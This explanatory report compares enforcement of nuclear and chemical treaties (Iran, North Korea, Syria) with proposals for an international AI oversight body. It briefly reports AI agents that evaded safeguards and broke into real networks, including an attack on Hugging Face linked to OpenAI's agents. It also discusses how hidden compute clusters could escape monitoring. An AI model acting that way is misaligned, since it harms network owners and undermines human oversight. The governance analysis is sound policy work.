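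The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after its finding. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report, gives the vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was Iran's first referral in 20 years. Few diplomats expected much from it, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

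Before Grossi briefed the Security Council on 27 October, the members had to vote on whether to hold the meeting. They adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Russia and China against, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

In November 2026 inspectors could still visit only the Bushehr power station. By the IAEA's count, 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, including three units at Bushehr, were undamaged by the attacks of June 2025. Bomb damage therefore does not fully explain why Iran keeps inspectors out of its other facilities. Iran also argues that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. In a 13 November report, Grossi suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

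The IAEA's last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven times the "significant quantity" of 25 kg and enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium before the war. The agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but its inspectors have not been able to check. It also cannot verify the location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

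### Sanctions that returned without a vote

By the time of the referral, UN sanctions on Iran had already returned through a procedure known as "snapback". The 2015 deal's negotiators had designed it so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the sanctions' return. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue Iran's sanctions relief, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

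Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025 that Iran was breaking the 2015 nuclear deal, and the UN says its sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September. Russia and China reject the return of the sanctions. They argue that the whole arrangement expired in October 2025 and that the three governments had lost the right to restore sanctions by breaking the deal themselves. The United States faced a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Security Council refused to recognise that attempt.

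The dispute has left the sanctions with little international monitoring. The UN committee responsible for overseeing them had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the committee's panel of experts. Britain replied that the sanctions still bound every UN member, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports. Snapback restored the sanctions in law within a month, but it could not make Russia or China apply them.

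### North Korea's withdrawal

In June 1993 North Korea suspended its first attempt to leave the NPT, one day before its three months' notice ran out. In October 2002 the United States accused it of having a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras at Yongbyon, where about 8,000 used fuel rods were in storage, and expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

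Many governments doubted that a state could count earlier notice in this way, and the NPT's members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. The dispute had no practical effect. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003, and the Council discussed it in April but could not agree on even a statement. Meanwhile, North Korea extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions in response five days later.

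The IAEA's inspectors knew which fuel rods were in the store and gave a clear warning as soon as they could no longer watch them. But China, North Korea's main ally, opposed sanctions, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. The NPT's withdrawal clause also helped North Korea, since it allows a state to build up nuclear expertise inside the treaty and then leave. Some governments have since proposed that a state that withdraws should remain answerable for earlier violations and return equipment it obtained for peaceful use, but the NPT's members have not adopted a binding rule.

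### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, under threat of American air strikes and after a deal between the United States and Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had taken the last of them out of the country for destruction.

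OPCW staff soon found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving them. Meanwhile, from 2014, helicopters dropped chlorine on opposition-held towns, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission that could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but it had no mandate to identify who. The Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW body in 2015 to do that. This body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the attack at Khan Shaykhun, and the militant group Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the body's renewal, and it closed in November 2017.

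OPCW members responded by moving attribution to the OPCW itself, where Russia had no veto. In June 2018, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team examined munition fragments, flight records, medical evidence and witness accounts. It named those it had "reasonable grounds" to hold responsible, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

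The team's first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received this penalty before, according to AP (2026).

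The suspension did Syria little harm and came four years after the attacks. Its effect on Syria's behaviour is hard to judge, because the latest attack that the team has attributed to the government, at Douma in April 2018, took place before the suspension. Between that attack and the suspension, the front lines moved and three Western governments bombed Syrian chemical sites.

OPCW inspectors made real progress on Syria's hidden chemical weapons only after Assad's government fell in December 2024. Assad's officials had declared 26 sites. In January 2026, the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the weapons programme. In May, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July, the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in the organisation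 by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and that in early November a team identified what was probably equipment connected with making or using chemical weapons. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria's delegation to the OPCW's November conference asked for a timetable to finish the work and end the exceptional measures against the country.

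### Russia in Ukraine

In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. It also accused them of using riot control agents to drive soldiers out of trenches, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids, although it allows police to use the same chemicals. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

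The OPCW has confirmed much less. In May 2024 it considered the accusations from both sides insufficiently substantiated. Its laboratories later found the riot control agent CS in the three sets of samples that Ukraine supplied, but its reports on them did not confirm chloropicrin. The reports also did not name who had used the CS, which laboratory analysis cannot establish. The OPCW's attribution team has a standing mandate only for Syria, but a state investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the attackers.

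Governments have acted on their own evidence. Britain sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops in October 2024, before the OPCW had published its first laboratory results from Ukraine. After the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats within ten days, and allied countries expelled more than 100 others before the OPCW confirmed the nerve agent. Such action is quick, but it mainly persuades governments that already trust the accuser.

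### Did inspection fail, or did governments?

IAEA and OPCW inspectors were right about North Korea's plutonium, Iran's undeclared uranium and the gaps in Syria's declaration. In each case, they were right years before governments agreed on a penalty or the facts came fully to light, so most of the delay came after the inspectors' warnings. Inspectors also missed serious violations. An opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, and Syria kept bombs hidden for a decade while inspectors visited the country.

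The warnings were also incomplete. The OPCW knew that Syria's declaration was wrong but not where the bombs were, and the IAEA could say that Iran had hidden nuclear work but not that it was about to build a weapon. A government that wants to protect an ally can use such gaps to argue for waiting, though even complete evidence might not have changed Russia's votes on Syria.

Governments did act on the warnings about Iran, using them to justify sanctions, negotiations and possibly war. As The Business Times notes, military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The bombing badly damaged the enrichment plants but also ended inspections that had been almost daily, so the outside world now knows less about Iran's uranium than before. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 also penalised Iran while inspectors were reporting that it complied, and a state that expects punishment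 whether or not it complies has less reason to let inspectors in.

Weak enforcement also makes detection less useful as a deterrent. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a state would keep to a deal if cheating carried at least a 40 per cent chance of discovery. That assumes a state always loses the benefits of the deal when it is caught. If it loses them only half the time, inspectors need an 80 per cent chance of catching it. If it loses them less than 40 per cent of the time, even perfect inspection is not enough to deter cheating.

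### Response times for AI

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first sanctions | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| North Korea | IAEA report to the Security Council, February 2003 | UN nuclear sanctions, October 2006 | 3 years 8 months |
| Syria | Ltamenah attacks, March 2017 | Loss of voting rights, April 2021 | 4 years 1 month |
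| Iran, second referral | Finding, June 2025 | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 months |
| Iran, snapback | Notice, August 2025 | Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | 30 days |

In the 454 days between the Board's finding on Iran and its report to the Security Council, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could complete 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, one after another, at 29 days each. A single run would finish within the 30 days of snapback. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would drop to about a quarter of its initial level over the 454 days, so many more sites could do the same work.

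Copying a trained model takes much less time than training it. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer a model with 100 billion weights, or 200 gigabytes, in under three minutes. Inspectors can weigh and ship away illegally enriched uranium that a state hands over, but a state that promises to delete a model cannot prove that it has kept no copy.

Sanctions imposed after a state has trained a prohibited model could still limit how widely the state uses it, because serving a large model to millions of users, or running thousands of copies to do research, takes many chips and a steady supply of power. Sanctions would do little if a few copies were enough to cause harm, for example by helping to plan a cyberattack.

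The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, which is faster than the Security Council has ever acted. But making the enriched uranium usually takes years and large plants, which gives governments time to act before that last step. The equivalent period for a forbidden training run is the time it takes to assemble the chips. If an agreement let governments act only once the run began, they would lose most of their warning time.

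### Responses agreed in advance

An AI agreement could copy the central idea of snapback, under which a penalty takes effect unless members vote to stop it. The agreement would need to work much faster than snapback does, which would make mistakes more likely. Monitoring would also produce false alarms, and governments would not accept sanctions for each one.

The first response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse. When a monitor reported that a run had passed the limit, the rules could require the developer to pause it within hours, save its latest state and preserve all records while inspectors checked. If each chip earned $2 an hour, pausing a site of 100,000 chips would cost the owner about $4.8 million a day in revenue, and the parties could compensate the owner for a false alarm. Refusing to pause would itself be a violation, which inspectors could confirm without first determining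 what the model was for.

Heavier measures could follow after a few days unless a majority voted against them. Suspending chip deliveries is the most practical, because a handful of supplier countries could do it under their own laws without the Security Council. But the state would keep the chips it already had. A suspension would also work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or against China if it eventually made enough of its own.

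The main response those two countries agree on in advance might have to be release from the limit. If one side broke the limit and did not return to compliance within a set time, the other could resume training too. This threat is believable because the wronged side would want to carry it out, but doing so would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The Iranian case also suggests that an agreement should specify who may trigger a response and how long they keep that power. The governments that used snapback in 2025 were accused of having broken the deal first. They were also under pressure to use the procedure before it expired, while talks were unfinished and inspectors were mostly shut out. An AI agreement could give an independent panel the power to trigger the first pause, and make that power last as long as the limits do.

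### Separating attribution from punishment

The Syrian case is a better model for establishing facts than for acting on them. A technical team named the perpetrator in a public report, and governments then voted separately on the penalty. States that opposed the penalty could not change the report, and their votes were recorded. The earlier UN–OPCW body had also produced accurate findings, but it could exist only with the Security Council's consent.

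If a monitored data centre broke a limit, an AI body could easily attribute the breach because it would already know the owner. Attribution would matter more for a hidden training run, a theft of model weights or an attack by AI agents. Victims can often trace an attack only to rented servers, and in the attack on Hugging Face, the link to OpenAI's agents came from OpenAI's own records. Investigators would need a right to see such records, and the developer's government could not be allowed to withhold them while it prepared its own account.

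AI investigators would also need to work faster than the team in Syria, which published its first report three years after the attacks it described. An early report could support a temporary pause if it met a standard like "reasonable grounds", while lasting penalties could require a later report that met a higher standard. The investigators should state their confidence in each report so that governments could not present a provisional finding as proof.

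Formal separation will not convince every government. Iran accuses the IAEA of politically influenced reporting. In November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had to write to Iran that inspectors would protect what they learned.

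## Proposals for an international AI body

Many proposals for an international AI body name the IAEA as a model, but they borrow different parts of it. In some, the body would send inspectors to enforce limits on training. In others, it would set common tests or give governments a place to meet when a model becomes dangerous.

### OpenAI's inspectorate

On 22 May 2023, six days after his Senate testimony, Sam Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short essay on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an agency like the IAEA to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes an agency that could inspect AI systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed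 a model.

OpenAI's founders suggested that companies could start following such rules voluntarily and that individual governments could then put them into law. They did not say who would run the agency or what would happen to a country that refused inspection.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. An advisory body he appointed later that year published its final report in September 2024. The report recommended a scientific panel and regular talks between governments, but did not recommend an agency for the time being. The General Assembly created the panel and the talks in August 2025.

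Altman's requests had also become more modest by September 2026, when he addressed the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings about new threats.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

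The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much more detailed than OpenAI's essay. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it at a declared site, where inspectors could check its use. Inspectors could also carry out challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites.

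These limits are low enough to change how inspectors would look for hidden clusters. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one small hidden cluster would pose little threat. But 1,600 of them could do it in 18 days while drawing about 2 megawatts. Power records and satellite images might reveal a site of 100,000 chips but would probably miss one of that size, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants.

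MIRI's draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The ban is meant to stop better algorithms from making the cap meaningless, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to check. A chip inventory would not reveal a researcher's new idea, and governments would have to decide which mathematics and computer science to forbid.

A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce MIRI's proposed treaty. Members could take "protective actions" against a country that kept building dangerous AI, including sabotage and military attacks on its hardware. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites ended most inspections there, which suggests that such attacks can also make a country harder to monitor. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for its treaty.

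### A regulator that companies pay for

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a less restrictive plan in July 2026. He had been working on it for months and said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were a "warning shot" that persuaded him to release it. Under the plan, leading AI companies would fund an international body staffed by independent technical experts and submit new models to it for up to 30 days before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

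Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded mostly by their fees. It can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. Its power comes from US law, which requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. An international AI body would have no such agency above it. Each country would have to pass a law requiring its companies to take part, and the press account does not explain how China would be persuaded to do so.

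Company funding would protect the body from the late government payments that have disrupted the IAEA and the OPCW. But it would make the body depend on the few companies it regulates. A compulsory fee, set by law and unaffected by test results, would reduce that risk.

A bigger weakness is that a review before release comes after training, when the developer already has the weights and may be using the model internally. Biometric Update points out that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A 30-day review might find dangerous abilities before the public could use them, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The body would need to inspect how companies contain a model from the start of testing.

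### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

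A News reported that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. But the signatories committed only to exploring it, and enabling verification could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

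The vagueness was partly deliberate. Stubb preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its link to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take up the idea.

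| | OpenAI's founders, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Hassabis, 2026 | Norwegian-Finnish call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Projects above a capability or computing threshold | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large chip clusters, some research | Release of frontier models | Frontier models; thresholds still to be negotiated |
| Who inspects | An international authority | A new international technical body | Independent experts | Outside evaluators, perhaps with a new institution |
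| Who decides | Left open | A coalition led by the United States and China | Independent experts, with details open | UN members would negotiate this |
| What follows a breach | Limits on deployment; penalties for states left open | Measures up to sabotage and military attack | No penalty reported; a slowdown if risks grow | None specified; states would meet when a model crosses a threshold |
| How China comes in | No specific plan | As a leading member | No plan reported | Open to its signature |
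| How companies come in | Voluntarily at first, then under national law | Under national law, with chips at declared sites | They pay for the body and submit models | Mandatory testing and outside evaluation |

### What the comparative studies found

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and norms
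- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint research
- sharing benefits or access

By this classification, the bodies proposed by OpenAI and MIRI would mainly enforce restrictions, while Hassabis's would mostly coordinate standards. The Norwegian-Finnish institution would combine several functions. A government could therefore support Hassabis's tests now and MIRI's inspectors later.

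Maas and Villalobos found the IAEA model especially common, and listed the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit among examples that AI researchers had rarely explored. They catalogued the ideas that had attracted attention by 2023 and left it to later research to assess how well each model works. They also warned that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how international politics has changed, since governments now tend to extend existing bodies and rules instead of creating new ones.

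*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, selected through searches of academic databases and the web. Hatz found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stressed the model's limits, including the difficulty of inspecting software. She still defends the comparison because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, show mistakes to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not alike.

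Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand nuclear technology to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze today's ranking of countries could fail for the same reason.

Hatz's conclusion that the analogy is useful deserves somewhat less weight because her selection criteria left out some writers who dismiss the comparison altogether. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, which was sensible for a review of lessons.

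### Is verification essential?

Wasil and colleagues make the strongest claim of the three studies, that verification is essential to international agreements on dual-use technology and that an AI agreement will probably need it too. They describe the purpose, powers and governance of each of the five agreements they studied, along with a case of actual or alleged non-compliance.

This method cannot show that inspections reduce cheating. The study looked for problems in every agreement and found some in each, with or without inspectors. Iran and Syria, for example, broke rules that international inspectors were checking. A fair comparison would have required data on how many states considered cheating under each agreement and decided against it.

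The five cases differ in technology as well as in rules. The only weapons ban among them without inspections covers biology, which is the hardest of the technologies to inspect, so secret Soviet laboratories might have survived under a stronger treaty too. Some of the credit the study gives to inspection is also doubtful. According to the study, the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections played a crucial role in its effectiveness, but no state had requested one by the time the study appeared.

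The US–Russian New START treaty is a better test because the weapons and the parties stayed the same while verification changed. Russia stopped allowing American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits anyway. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Losing inspections did not cause a rapid build-up, but it left the United States less sure of what Russia had. The United States could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile.

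Coe and Vaynman's reasoning supports the claim for AI better than these five cases do. In the earlier example, monitors needed a 40 per cent chance of exposing a cheat. If a successful secret programme were worth twice as much, they would need a 90 per cent chance. Governments that expect a decisive advantage from better AI will therefore want strong evidence that a rival is keeping to a limit, and their own satellites cannot show what a chip is computing.

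This argument applies to limits that a country would benefit from breaking. Governments need much less checking to agree on how to test a model or to exchange incident reports. Xinhua reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the Security Council to start with ways for states to evaluate frontier models and with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

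### Waiting for a Hiroshima

Several authors in Hatz's review argue that an AI agency would lack the political basis that nuclear control had. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government what nuclear weapons could do, while experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

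The nuclear record supports this objection less than its proponents assume. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima, the IAEA opened 12 years after the bombing, and the NPT took effect after 25. The bombing shocked both superpowers but did not give them a common interest. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

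Not every arms treaty needs a disaster to prompt it. States banned biological weapons without first suffering a biological attack on the scale of Hiroshima, though most generals did not want the weapons anyway. Smaller shocks have also led to agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating on and off since 1958, and completed the final talks in about ten days by leaving out underground tests.

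The AI incidents of summer 2026 have had some of this effect. Støre and Stubb's appeal refers to AI systems that evaded safeguards and broke into real networks, and around 400 scientists called for an international body in October. But President Trump drew a different conclusion from the same events. Shocks can speed up an agreement when the main powers already have a text they can accept, but those powers do not have one for AI.

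### Several bodies instead of one

Many of the studies that Hatz reviewed argue against copying any single institution. Some predict a "regime complex", a group of overlapping organisations with no single one in charge. One is already forming. The UN has its scientific panel and talks, several governments have AI safety institutes, and the EU enforces its own law. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, launched a group on the identity of AI agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update.

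Such a system lets countries join the parts they accept, and a veto in one body does not stop work in the others. A scientific panel benefits from members from all over the world, while a group that monitors the largest training runs could start with two countries. But companies can choose the weakest set of rules, governments can claim that another body is responsible, and poor countries cannot afford to attend every meeting.

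Nuclear control is a regime complex, with separate bodies for inspections, exports and sanctions, so the choice between one agency and several is also less stark than it appears. AI governance could divide the work similarly. However, checking compliance with a limit on training would require combining information from chip sales, data centre declarations and inspections. If three organisations each held one of these sets of information and refused to share it, a missing shipment of chips would be much easier to hide.

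### Years of negotiation

A treaty may take so long to negotiate that its rules are obsolete when they take effect. The IAEA's Statute came into force more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about fifty in that time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 22 years after the Biological Weapons Convention.

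One reply is to start with obligations that place little burden on governments, as states did after Chernobyl when they agreed to report nuclear accidents. Another is to agree on a framework first and add detailed limits in later protocols. Governments did this for the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in March 1985 and limits on damaging chemicals in September 1987. The same method was far slower for climate change. States signed a framework convention in 1992, but the first binding targets for cutting emissions did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never accepted them.

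A few companies produce most frontier AI, just as a few produced most ozone-damaging chemicals. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes, whereas an AI developer has no substitute for its most capable model. An agreement to limit frontier AI may therefore be closer in cost to a climate agreement than to the ozone agreement, even though it has to be reached faster than the ozone agreement was. The United States and China could shorten the process by first agreeing on limits and then inviting other countries to join, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did with the nuclear test ban.

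### Where governments stood in December 2026

Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

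The United States opposes a global AI regulator. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international discussions must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has even opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses research and has no power to regulate or inspect anyone. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

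The American government has been more willing to deal directly with China. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. The Center on International Cooperation describes the incident channel as narrow. The channel could reduce the risk that one country mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, but it does not limit training or give either side inspectors.

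Other governments want more say partly because they depend on American models. In June 2026 a US order to cut off foreign users led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone for 18 days because the company could not check nationality in real time, according to Biometric Update. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, wants each region to build its own models and be able to audit those it uses.

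Guterres supports the call and has urged UN members to explore the proposed institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, citing the ITU as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as one for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network, asking the General Assembly to open negotiations on the convention.

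The General Assembly's next step is an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, meant to build support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026) reports that representatives from 170 countries attended the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. It covered only civilian AI, which leaves out much of what the United States and China would most want to know about each other. In November, new co-chairs were planning the second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither the December meeting nor the second dialogue can adopt binding rules, so the General Assembly would have to decide separately to negotiate Singapore's convention.
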